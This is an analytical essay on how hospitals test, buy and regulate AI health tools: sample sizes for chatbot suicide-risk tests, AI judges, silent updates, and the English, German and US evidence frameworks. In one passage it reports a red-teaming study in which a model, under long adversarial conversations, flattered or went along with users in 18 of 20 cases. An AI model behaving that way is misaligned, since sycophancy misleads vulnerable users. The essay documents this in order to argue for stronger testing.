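No hospital will pay clinicians to read thousands of transcripts, so an AI judge has to assess them instead. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, on 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. This is encouraging, but an average can hide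 the most important errors. The four AI judges caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviours that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

The main judge also made the opposite mistake, reporting serious potential for harm in 3.9% of comparisons where a clinician had seen less. At that rate it would raise about 250 false alarms in 6,300 conversations, so a vendor would be right to reject a clause that treated its ratings as final. Reviewing those alarms and a tenth of the remaining transcripts, at five minutes each, would take a clinician about two weeks. If twenty hospitals shared the test, each would contribute about four hours of clinician time.

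Bentley and colleagues also advise against relying on a single judge from the same model family as the chatbot, in case it rates that family's responses too highly. They warn against using their test as a "comprehensive certification".

### How many conversations to test

Suppose the chatbot fails critically in a fraction p of conversations. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the hospital sees no failures, it can rule out any p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This rule of thumb is behind the 0.75% limit for PatientGPT's pilot. It also means that the hospital needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

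Most published tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a well-known set of 313 prompts. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts.

A rule that allows no failures is also hard on good vendors. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations is ten times better than the clause demands, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The hospital can reduce this by running a longer test and allowing a failure or two. Each of these tests gives patients the same protection:

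| Failures allowed | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of rejecting a chatbot that fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 8% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 3% |

The sample clause uses the last row. The hospital and vendor must choose the row before testing, because a vendor that could switch to a lower row after each failure would get several chances to pass.

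A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 would still allow 50 failures if a vendor's chatbot had 50,000 conversations with suicidal users across all the hospitals that use it. To show that the chatbot would probably fail in no more than one of those conversations, the vendor would need about 150,000 test conversations without a failure. Testing can rule out a bad chatbot at a reasonable price, but beyond some point a hospital would do better to spend the money on clinicians who can take over such conversations.

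The AI judge's mistakes also weaken the result. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures and nobody checks its verdicts, 3,000 conversations with no reported failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 800.

All of this assumes the conversations are independent, but a vendor could easily reach 3,000 by running 200 patients 15 times each. Suppose the chatbot always fails with 1% of patients, perhaps those who mention their plan as a joke. There is a 13% chance that the 200 include no such patient, in which case all 3,000 conversations would go well even though the true failure rate is ten times the limit. Bentley and colleagues made their 90 conversations from ten patient profiles, which was enough for comparing judges but would be far too few for this clause.

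Repeated runs are more useful than a single run for checking a repair. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for a small Llama model, a single run of a prompt matched the majority verdict of 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. If a chatbot failed with a particular patient, one good answer after the repair is weak evidence that the vendor has fixed the fault.

### Why real patients differ from test patients

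The sample size protects the hospital against bad luck in drawing test cases, but not against test cases that are unlike its patients. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.05% of conversations where the patient openly mentions suicide and in 1% where the patient only hints at it. If hints make up a fifth of the test conversations, the measured failure rate will be 0.24%. If they make up four fifths of real conversations, the real rate will be 0.81%, more than three times as high. A larger test with the same mix of conversations would still give a rate of about 0.24%.

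Simulated patients are particularly likely to get this mix wrong. Bentley and colleagues instructed their simulated patients how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians who read the conversations identified the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians also found the patients' communication only somewhat realistic, and some remarked that the patients repeated themselves. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients resembled real users, but the real conversations used for comparison came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so this finding is little evidence that simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

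Real conversations can also last longer than tests. In *DistressBench*, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several messages, rarely more than three of them from the user. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges in which people tried to lead one model astray. The model did something wrong in 18 of them, most often flattering the user or going along with them. These were deliberate attacks on a single inexpensive model, so they can't show how often chatbots fail with ordinary patients, but the results suggest that a chatbot can pass a short test and still fail late in a long conversation.

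A hospital can reduce the gap by writing its first profiles from calls to its own crisis and nurse lines. After launch, it can add the kinds of conversation it finds through monitoring.

### What the existing templates provide

Few hospitals have the staff to write such a clause from scratch, but they can copy some of what they need from the European Commission's clauses. These require the supplier to test the product against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is close to the language of the sample clause. The buyer may audit once a year, and a supplier that doesn't correct a failing by the deadline in the audit report is in default. The buyer pays for the auditor, but doesn't have to cover the supplier's own costs if the audit finds a breach.

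The EU model clauses for AI procurement don't set thresholds. Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and security, refers to two annexes. Annex G consists of a heading and the sentence "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Annex H asks for a description of the supplier's measures and adds general text about resisting errors and attacks. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls Article 8 an "empty shell". He expects buyers to fill the gaps by citing an industry standard, negotiating with the vendor or asking bidders to propose their own levels. In each case, somebody other than the buyer sets the requirement. He argues that the few buyers with the skill to fill in the annexes properly would hardly have needed the template.

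The Commission's defence is that a template has to leave room for each use. It asked buyers to adapt the 2023 version to their organisation and purchase, according to its *EU model contractual AI clauses* page. An article published by the Oregon State Bar likewise says that such clauses cannot suit everyone, and that even the Commission's lighter version may be excessive for a tool that drafts marketing copy under human supervision. These differences justify leaving numerical thresholds out of a template, since 99% accuracy might be more than a translation tool needs but dangerously low for a triage chatbot. The template should still include a test method, because the arithmetic of sample sizes is the same for every product, and thousands of hospitals and agencies are buying a few common kinds of chatbot. Sanchez-Graells wants a library of developed options for each annex, which would let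 a buyer start from a tested example and change the numbers.

IEEE's procurement standard, IEEE 3119-2025, is much longer, at 177 pages, and costs €167. According to IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, it guides a government buyer through six processes, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. IEEE's training course on the standard comes with 26 tools, mainly for deciding how much risk to accept, scoring vendors and keeping a risk register. These could help a hospital realise that it needs a clause about suicidal users, but they are mostly process requirements for the buyer, and the standard's published scope lists no pass marks for any kind of product. The standard also excludes systems that a buyer builds in-house, so it would help little with the layer that Vanderbilt added to OpenAI's model.

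The Open Contracting Partnership's guide, *Contract clauses*, is less detailed and more cautious. It says that a good contract is short and clear, that even the strictest contract is not a failsafe, and that unrealistic demands on accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail. For an off-the-shelf product, it suggests comparing the vendor's standard terms with what the buyer needs. This is realistic for a small hospital, but it means the vendor's lawyers write the first draft, and they have little reason to include a failure rate.

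### Why one test is not enough

A hospital's chatbot can pass its acceptance test and then behave differently after an update that nobody tells the hospital about. Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves and is not publicly disclosed. The update may change the model itself or something around it, such as a safety filter or the rules that decide which model handles a query.

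A hospital cannot tell from a product's name which version of a model it is getting. Software calls the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model by the name "deepseek-chat", which covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Other developers also offer names that always point to a recent version, which lets vendors get improvements without any work. Five of the nine companies document a fixed version that a vendor can choose instead, and a hospital should insist on it where it exists. However, the filters around the model can still change when its version is fixed.

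These changes can be large. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They also cite bugs at Anthropic in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for a Claude model. In their own small trial, a piece of database code from Claude passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, though ordinary randomness could also explain it.

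The European Commission's clauses require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the supplier had not planned for it in its first assessment and it either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the product's purpose. But nobody knows whether a new model affects compliance until someone tests it, and a supplier has no duty to reassess if it believes its update is harmless.

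A better trigger is one that both sides can observe. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring disclosure of any change to a component, such as the system prompt or a filter, and a full re-evaluation after a large enough shift in capabilities or refusals. Chishti and colleagues would let an update go live only if it passes the customer's own tests. They admit that they set their pass marks by intuition, and that strict marks may cause false alarms while lenient ones may let faults through. The calculations above offer one way to set pass marks.

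Running 6,300 conversations after every small change would be excessive, so the sample clause includes a short test. *RADE* (2026) recommends using a fixed set of cases, so that versions can be compared, and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. If a hospital ran 500 of each and found no failures, it could rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. The test would catch a serious deterioration, but it would often miss a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

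*RADE* suggests measuring how often the type of outcome on the fixed cases changes from one version to the next. If the old chatbot escalated a patient to a clinician and the new one answers instead, that counts as a change. Fifteen changes in 500 cases would be a rate of 3%, and clinicians could read all fifteen to see whether the update had made the responses better or worse. The measure misses changes within a type, so it would not detect a crisis message that now gave the wrong phone number.

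The hospital needs the monthly test because a vendor cannot announce a change that its model developer never mentioned. It also needs written permission to run the test, because six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking in their terms, either outright or through broader bans on competitive use that might cover it. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids unannounced changes by the developer, since the model changes only when the vendor replaces it.

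## Evidence frameworks for digital health products

Writing and testing a procurement clause is a lot of work for one hospital. Some health systems do part of this work by publishing an evidence framework, which sets out what proof a digital health product needs, usually more for riskier products. A vendor can then prepare one set of evidence for every hospital, and a small hospital can use requirements it could not have written alone. The drawback is that very different products have to fit the same scheme.

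AI scribes show how well evidence frameworks fit AI products. A scribe, which English health officials call ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. It looks like office software, and vendors sell it mainly as a way to save doctors time. But if it leaves out a penicillin allergy, or turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain", the next doctor to read the note may act on the mistake.

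### England's risk tiers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on what is worth paying for. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated August 2022) contains 21 standards and sorts products into three tiers by intended purpose.

| Tier | What the product does | Example | Standards that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
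| A | Saves money or staff time, and is unlikely to have a measurable effect on individual patients | Prescribing software that gives no advice about particular patients | 17 |
| B | Helps patients communicate, keep a health diary or find general health information | A mood diary | 20 |
| C | Informs or drives clinical decisions, diagnoses or treats | Triage based on a patient's symptoms | 21 |

The standards cover topics from data protection to carbon emissions, and most of them apply to every tier. The one that applies only to tier C is the most demanding, because it requires evidence that the product works. For a product that treats a condition, NICE wants at least one high-quality study in which some patients receive the product, preferably a randomised trial. It also wants at least one high-quality study for a triage tool, but that study can measure the tool's accuracy or its agreement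 with existing tests.

NICE warns that accuracy alone does not show that a diagnostic tool helps anyone. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The Danish company Corti makes an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which human operators miss about a quarter of the time. In a Danish trial, the system recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, but operators who had its help did not do significantly better than before. Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have made the operators trust the system less, or that these operators were already too good to improve much.

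A chatbot like PatientGPT would belong in tier C, because it uses patients' symptoms to direct them to care. The scribe is harder to place because it fits descriptions of two tiers. Products that save staff time belong in tier A, where vendors need no study of effectiveness. Products that record data and pass it to a professional to inform later decisions belong in tier C, and clinical notes are largely used for this. NICE classifies products by what the manufacturer intends them to do, so a vendor that advertises only the time saved could reasonably argue for tier A. If the vendor later added a feature that suggested diagnoses, the scribe would move to tier C and need a new evaluation.

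Even in tier A, the vendor should show that the scribe worked in a British pilot. This can be a statement from the pilot site that the scribe performed as expected and had no unintended bad effects. For AI products, NICE suggests a "silent mode" run, in which the product processes the hospital's own data but nobody uses the output. The vendor and buyer should also agree on how to monitor performance after launch.

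NICE's framework is not compulsory, so a product that meets none of its standards faces no automatic penalty, and an NHS hospital may still buy it.

### The form that NHS buyers use

NHS buyers are more likely to insist on NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The manufacturer fills in a standard form, attaches supporting documents and keeps both up to date for each version of the product. The buyer's own specialists then assess them. For example, a clinical safety officer reads the part on clinical safety.

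NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes the assessment to developers as not legally required but essential, because buyers use it as a minimum baseline. A vendor that fails it therefore loses sales. Some of what the form covers, such as data protection, is separately required by law.

In February 2026, NHS England revised the form, cutting the number of questions by a quarter and dropping a rule that the manufacturer's clinical safety officer must have taken NHS training. NHS England also tells buyers not to write their own versions of the form, since these delay purchases. A hospital may still make additional requests, so it could add the clause about suicidal users as long as the clause did not repeat anything in the form.

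A standard form saves vendors from answering the same question differently for each hospital. It saves hospitals less work, because each one still has to assess the answers. NHS England does not endorse any outside certificate for DTAC, although it is considering a certification scheme and a central store for completed forms.

The form does not cover general-purpose software used in a hospital. NHS England gives HR and finance systems as examples, but the exclusion could also apply to a general-purpose chatbot. A company that sells a dedicated scribe would have to complete the form, but a doctor who asked an ordinary chatbot to turn a transcript into a note might be using a product that nobody had assessed.

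### The safety case

The clinical safety part of DTAC relies on DCB0129, a standard for manufacturers of health IT. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Its companion, DCB0160, applies to organisations that deploy health IT. It requires a hospital, for example, to assess and manage the risks of using the product in its own setting.

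The most important of these documents is the clinical safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in a given use. Sujan and colleagues trace safety cases to the nuclear industry and contrast them with compliance checks, where people assume that a product is safe if its maker followed the technical standards. Whoever writes a safety case has to identify what could go wrong with this product in this place and show what the maker has done about it. For example, when Sujan and colleagues planned a safety case for using Corti's system in the Welsh ambulance service, they noted that Corti would have to show that the system could handle calls in Welsh, even though it had few such calls to learn from. A general checklist for health products would probably not include that question.

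One obvious hazard with the scribe is a dangerous error in a note, and the obvious safeguard is to have a doctor read every draft. Suppose 1 draft in 200 contains such an error and a clinic produces 40,000 notes a year, so 200 drafts a year are dangerous. If the doctors catch 80% of the errors, 40 get into patients' records. If the doctors are busy and catch only half, 100 do.

The vendor can measure the scribe's error rate by testing it, and a hospital can check that rate in silent mode. Neither test shows how many errors doctors catch, because nobody relies on the drafts during the test. The hospital has to measure this with its own doctors, perhaps by planting errors in some drafts during training, which is a good reason to have a separate standard for hospitals. The vendor sells the scribe as a way to save time, but doctors who save more time by approving their notes faster are likely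 to catch fewer errors.

Despite the importance of DCB0129 and DCB0160, NHS bodies only have to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since changed the law to require compliance with information standards of this kind and to cover IT suppliers. But the stronger duty does not apply to the current versions of the two standards, which date from 2018. NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. The NHS *Clinical Risk Management* page gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on both standards.

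Enforcement is weak too. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025, and participants consistently called the existing compliance mechanisms insufficient. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports research that found NHS organisations "systematically failing" to comply. NHS England also accepts that the standards do not adequately address AI or ambient voice technology, so the scribe is among the products they fit worst.

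### Germany pays for proof

Germany gives vendors a much stronger reason to produce evidence. Under a law passed in 2019, doctors can prescribe digital health applications (DiGA) from an official list, and statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. To qualify, an app must already be a certified medical device and meet other requirements, such as those on data protection. Its manufacturer must also show that it benefits patients, either medically or by improving how they receive care, which normally takes a study comparing patients who use the app with patients who do not.

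A manufacturer that has not finished such a study can apply for provisional listing by submitting early data and a plan for the full study. It then normally has 12 months to prove a benefit, and BfArM can extend this deadline by up to another 12. Insurers pay for the app in the meantime. If the manufacturer cannot prove a benefit, BfArM removes the app and the manufacturer loses this income.

Most manufacturers have used the provisional route. Only about one in five of the apps that BfArM had admitted by the end of 2024 had proved a benefit on entry, according to the national association of statutory health insurers, which wants to pay for fewer apps. More of the provisionally admitted apps have since proved a benefit than have left the list without proving one. These proofs vary in strength. Patients in the studies know whether they have the app, and many studies rely on patients' own symptom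 ratings, so some of the measured benefit may come from expecting to feel better.

This test would not apply to the scribe, because a DiGA has to be for the patient's use, alone or with a clinician, and a tool that only the doctor uses counts as practice equipment. A German hospital can still buy a scribe from its own budget, subject to general law on data protection and medical devices, but the DiGA requirements don't apply. The two countries therefore treat the scribe very differently from, for example, an app for depression.

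| | AI scribe | App that treats depression |
|---|---|---|
| England | A DTAC form, a safety case from the vendor and another from the hospital. NICE also wants evidence from a pilot, but no study of effectiveness if the scribe is in tier A | The same documents and pilot. NICE also wants at least one high-quality study of the app in patients |
| Germany, DiGA route | Not eligible, so no requirements and no reimbursement | A comparative study, by the end of provisional listing at the latest |

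England sets requirements for nearly every digital health product but has little power to penalise suppliers who respond poorly. Germany's DiGA route covers far fewer products, but manufacturers lose payment if they fail to prove a benefit. An AI scribe that leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes is dangerous in both countries, and England's safety case is more useful against that danger because the German scheme excludes scribes.

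### American labels

The US government relied on disclosure instead. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems. Hospitals rely on certification to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so software makers have a strong reason to seek it.

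ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule set requirements for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software offering such a tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered the tool's developer and funding, purpose, known risks, training data, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes had to be in plain language and available in the software or through a link from it.

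The rule did not set a minimum level of performance, so a sepsis alert that missed half of all cases could comply if its maker disclosed this. The rule also concerned decision support, so it probably did not apply to an AI scribe that only wrote up what people had said.

*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), which ONC proposed soon afterward, would remove 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and all of the AI "model card" requirements. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that ONC gave two reasons for removing the model card requirements: nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

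The final rule was milder overall. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 criteria and revises seven. It still eliminates the model cards, as Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*, and with them the duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives 28 October 2026 as the publication date, with most of the rule taking effect 60 days later and some parts on 1 January 2027. ONC argues that developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and that easier certification will bring more competitors into the market.

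ONC is partly right about usefulness, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert will not stop to read about training data. But a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts might, and so might a safety officer investigating why one of them missed a patient. ONC also proposed the removal within about a year of the duty taking effect, which left little time for anyone to demonstrate a benefit.

A hospital can still require the same 31 items in its contract, but each hospital now has to ask for them itself. A vendor that refuses a small hospital loses one sale, rather than the certificate it would have lost by refusing ONC.

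The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, offers a model card that buyers can ask vendors to complete. The vendor states the product's intended use, known risks and limitations, training data, and results for usefulness, fairness and safety. CHAI compares the card to a nutrition label. Completing it is voluntary, and a vendor that leaves a box empty faces consequences only if a buyer objects. A committee that receives the card from several vendors can at least see which of them left out safety results.

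### Who observes the product

All of these schemes produce documents. They differ in whether somebody has to watch the product work before the documents can exist.

| Framework | Whether anybody observes the product | What follows from falling short |
|---|---|---|
| NICE framework | Yes, in a pilot and, for tier C, in studies | Nothing automatic |
| DTAC | Not necessarily. The buyer's specialists assess the form and its supporting documents | The buyer may refuse to buy |
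| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Only as far as the safety case relies on tests | Nothing automatic |
| DiGA | Yes, in a comparative study of patients | No listing, or removal from the list |
| US source attributes, until HTI-5 takes effect | By the developer, in its own validation | Loss of certification for failing to disclose, but not for poor results |
| CHAI model card | By the vendor, in its own tests | Nothing automatic |

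None of these frameworks sets a pass mark for what a product tells its users, such as the sample clause's limit of 1 critical failure in 1,000 conversations. The DiGA route comes closest to a real test, and patients' health is a better measure than the app's answers for deciding whether to pay for an app. But studies of patients' health are bad at detecting rare dangers. If an app gave dangerous advice to 1 user in 1,000, a study of 200 users would have an 82% chance of including no such case. The app could reduce depression on average, earn a permanent listing and still occasionally give dangerous advice to a suicidal patient.

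NICE's silent mode is closest to the acceptance test that a hospital might run on a chatbot. It works best when the product's input, such as a scan or a recorded consultation, doesn't depend on its output. A hospital can give an AI scribe 1,000 recordings and compare its drafts with the doctors' notes. A patient chatbot is much harder to test this way because the patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. To test one, the hospital needs simulated patients or a supervised pilot.

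A safety case can use either kind of result. A manufacturer could cite the 6,300-conversation test as evidence that the chatbot handles suicidal users well, and the hospital's safety officer could reject the argument if the test was too small. But DCB0129 does not specify that test, so an inexperienced assessor might also accept a safety case that relies on a written policy and a confident tone.

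### Software that keeps changing

These schemes were designed mostly for software that a company builds, checks and then sells for years. NHS England gives the shift to frequent small releases as one reason for reviewing its safety standards. Frequent releases are also a problem for the DTAC form, because manufacturers are supposed to keep a form for each version of a product. Concentric Health, a British company whose software records patients' consent to treatment, releases changes continuously, and its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* page says that its form corresponds to "the latest production version". This is reasonable, since it would make little sense to complete a new form for every minor change. But a hospital that assessed the form in May has in effect assessed how the company makes changes, and has no form that describes the version it will be using in November.

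NICE went furthest in adapting its scheme to AI. Since 2022, it has asked vendors of AI products to agree with the buyer on how often the algorithm will retrain, where the new data will come from, how they will detect worse performance in particular patient groups, and whom they will tell. This works for a vendor that trains its own model on hospital data, but less well for the scribe if its vendor rents a language model from another company, because that vendor has no retraining schedule to share.

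The same problem affects NICE's standard on data, which treats it as a sign of quality if a company can name the datasets that trained the product and give their size, source and patient mix. A vendor that builds on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually cannot do this, because the developer does not publish the details. The vendor can describe the recordings it used to test the scribe, which would be more useful to a hospital. Buyers should let thorough testing on suitable patients make up for missing details about the training data.

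Language models also make NICE's tiers harder to apply, because the tiers depend on a product's intended purpose. A chatbot sold to give general advice on sleep would be in tier B, but users will also tell it about their chest pain and suicidal thoughts, and it will answer unless the vendor prevents it. Under NICE's definition, the intended purpose should take account of how people are likely to use the product, so a hospital could reasonably treat the chatbot as tier C until the vendor showed that it reliably passed such users on to a human.

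The problem is hardest in Germany, because a study takes so long. Manufacturers have to tell BfArM about significant changes to a listed app, but the study's results still come from the versions that patients used at the time. At DeepSeek's rate of ten releases in nineteen months, a 12-month study would cover about six models. A manufacturer could keep the same model throughout if its supplier allowed this, but patients would then receive an outdated model, and the manufacturer would have to show afterwards that the result still held for the new one. A practical compromise would be to prove the benefit once and then rely on retests like those in the sample clause.

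### Lighter evidence for new products

NICE has a reduced set of 16 standards for products in programmes that help companies gather evidence. The set omits the requirements for evidence of effectiveness, evidence from real use, two kinds of economic analysis and proof that the product can handle the expected number of users. It keeps the safety and quality standards and the requirement for a monitoring plan.

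The argument for requiring less evidence from new products is that some evidence can only come from using them. A company cannot show that its AI scribe works in British clinics until a British clinic has tried it. If every hospital waits for proof from another hospital, good products never get started, and the only companies that survive will be those rich enough to pay for a large trial before their first sale. If an app does relieve depression, a two-year delay also keeps it from patients who could have benefited in that time. Language models change so quickly that a company that finished its trial before selling anything would be selling a two-year-old product.

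The reply is that early patients bear a risk to produce information that mainly benefits the company and later patients, and that this early period can last a long time. Once a hospital has reorganised its clinics around an AI scribe, removing it is expensive and the vendor has less reason to finish an inconvenient study, so a temporary exemption can easily become permanent if it has no end date.

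In Germany, a provisionally listed app can earn money only for a limited time unless its manufacturer proves a benefit. NICE's reduced standards have no deadline of their own, so any time limit depends on the rules of the programme that uses them. A hospital taking part in such a programme could copy the German approach by adding a contract term that the product will be withdrawn on a fixed date unless it has met the remaining standards.

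It is also much more reasonable to wait for some kinds of evidence than for others. A new company cannot be expected to have a randomised trial, but it can run its scribe silently on recorded consultations in a few weeks, without any risk to patients. NICE lists silent mode under evidence from real use, one of the standards it drops for early products. Dropping the requirement for a completed pilot makes sense, since the programme is itself the pilot, but a hospital should still ask for the silent test before the first doctor relies on a draft.

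A vendor can also offer a free trial, which may bypass the purchasing department. NHS England tells hospitals to carry out a DTAC assessment even for a free trial, and to record which version of the product they tried.

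## How hospitals buy AI and what they check

An evidence framework protects patients only if hospitals ask for the evidence and use it to decide what to buy. Many American hospitals never decide separately whether to buy AI, because their AI comes with software they already have.

### AI from the record-system vendor

American hospitals have adopted AI quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimate that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey. They estimate that 77% used generative AI, which writes things like clinical notes, and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. The share using generative AI built into their electronic record systems nearly doubled in a year, from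 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, at 73% of hospitals. About a third (32%) had a chatbot for patients.

The company that supplies a hospital's record system has a lot of influence over which AI the hospital uses. More than half of the hospitals used Epic, the market leader, and these were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar hospitals with other systems. Hospitals that used AI from their record-system vendor reported about 2.5 more uses for AI than those that did not. Where hospitals got their AI depended on the task: 77% of those that used AI to draft messages to patients got it only from their record-system vendor, while 83% of those with a patient chatbot got it only from somewhere else.

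A hospital that buys a chatbot from an outside company has to choose a vendor and sign a contract, which gives it an obvious time to set conditions. A hospital that wants its record system to draft messages may only have to turn on a feature, under a contract it signed years earlier. In that case, it has no rival bids to score. It also can't credibly threaten to leave over one bad feature, because replacing the record system would cost far more than the feature is worth. But if the record-system vendor repairs a fault, the repair can reach all of its hospitals at once.

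### What hospitals say they test

A model that worked well on its developer's patients can do much worse on another hospital's, as happened with Epic's sepsis alert. Hospitals can guard against this with local validation, which means testing a product on their own data or in their own setting.

In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used earlier rounds of the same survey to measure how many hospitals check their predictive models. Among hospitals with such models, the share that had checked all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that had checked for bias, such as worse performance for some groups of patients, rose from 45% to 56.9%.

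Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted the 2024 answers differently and got figures four or five points lower. They also found that 46.7% of hospitals checked most of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, while 32.6% did none of these. If hospitals had chosen each check independently, fewer than one in five would have done all three. So hospitals mostly divide into those with a testing programme and those without one, and a vendor can sell to the second group without passing any local test.

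These are the hospitals' own answers, usually from whoever knew most about the hospital's technology. A hospital that compared a month of alerts with patients' charts and one that ran a full study could both say they had evaluated accuracy. We also can't tell from the answers how many models failed, or whether failing stopped a purchase. The questions covered only predictive models, so there are no equivalent figures for AI scribes or chatbots, which are harder to test.

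In 2024, 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% the year before. An increase that large may partly reflect a change in how hospitals answered, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed its model can hardly set conditions for the developer.

Hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly were less likely to be using generative AI already. Of those that did all three kinds of check, 40% already used it in their record system and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one kind, 61% already used it. Careful hospitals may take longer to buy. If they do, a vendor's first customers will tend to be less demanding, and the vendor may settle the product's design before the more demanding ones arrive.

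### A tender for chest-scan software

In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million fund to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional imaging networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) examines how ten of the networks chose between AI products. It draws on 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents, including the specifications and scoring summaries.

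Suppliers first had to get onto a national framework agreement, which is a purchasing arrangement, unlike the evidence frameworks in the previous section. Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* that a host organisation checks suppliers against minimum criteria once and sets the terms on which NHS bodies can then buy from them. About £25 billion of the £30 billion that the NHS spends each year on outside products and services goes through such agreements. Suppliers of the chest software had to show that they met the requirements of the medical-device regulator, data protection law and Cyber Essentials (a British security certificate), but buyers can't tell from these conditions which product reads scans best.

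Each network had its own panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others, which wrote a specification and scored the bids. Networks received between four and nine bids, with an average of 6.6. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and only two won any contracts. This competition gave suppliers a strong incentive to offer what the panels rewarded.

The panels had trouble judging the bids. Several members told Ramsay and colleagues that the information did not help them make an informed decision, partly because suppliers sent so much of it and some was too technical. Some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. In response, some networks had each member score only the criteria in their own field, which reduced the reading but did not improve the evidence. The bids were also fairly generic. For example, some diagrams of how the software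 would connect to a network's computers did not match the computers described in the specification.

Panel members thought it would help to see the products working on their own systems. Trusts tested the software on past scans and ran it in "shadow mode" before using it on patients, but only after choosing a supplier. If the software had done badly in these tests, the network would have had to reopen a decision that had taken months.

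A network could instead shortlist three suppliers and have each product read the same set of past scans. With 300 scans that show cancer, the network could reliably distinguish a product that finds 90% of cancers from one that finds 80%, but with only 30, a gap of that size could easily be luck. A single trust might struggle to assemble 300 such scans, but a network of several trusts could. A panel would also find the results easier to use than more documents.

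Quality counted to some extent in the tenders, since most winning products had the highest quality scores in their tender. Every network also had to consider equity, but interviewees said this did not generally change which product was chosen, and some called it "box-ticking".

Every network received queries from losing bidders, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. A panel that expects a challenge may prefer criteria that are easy to defend in writing, even when others matter more to patients. A numerical test result is easier to defend than most, as long as the tender documents explained how the panel would use it.

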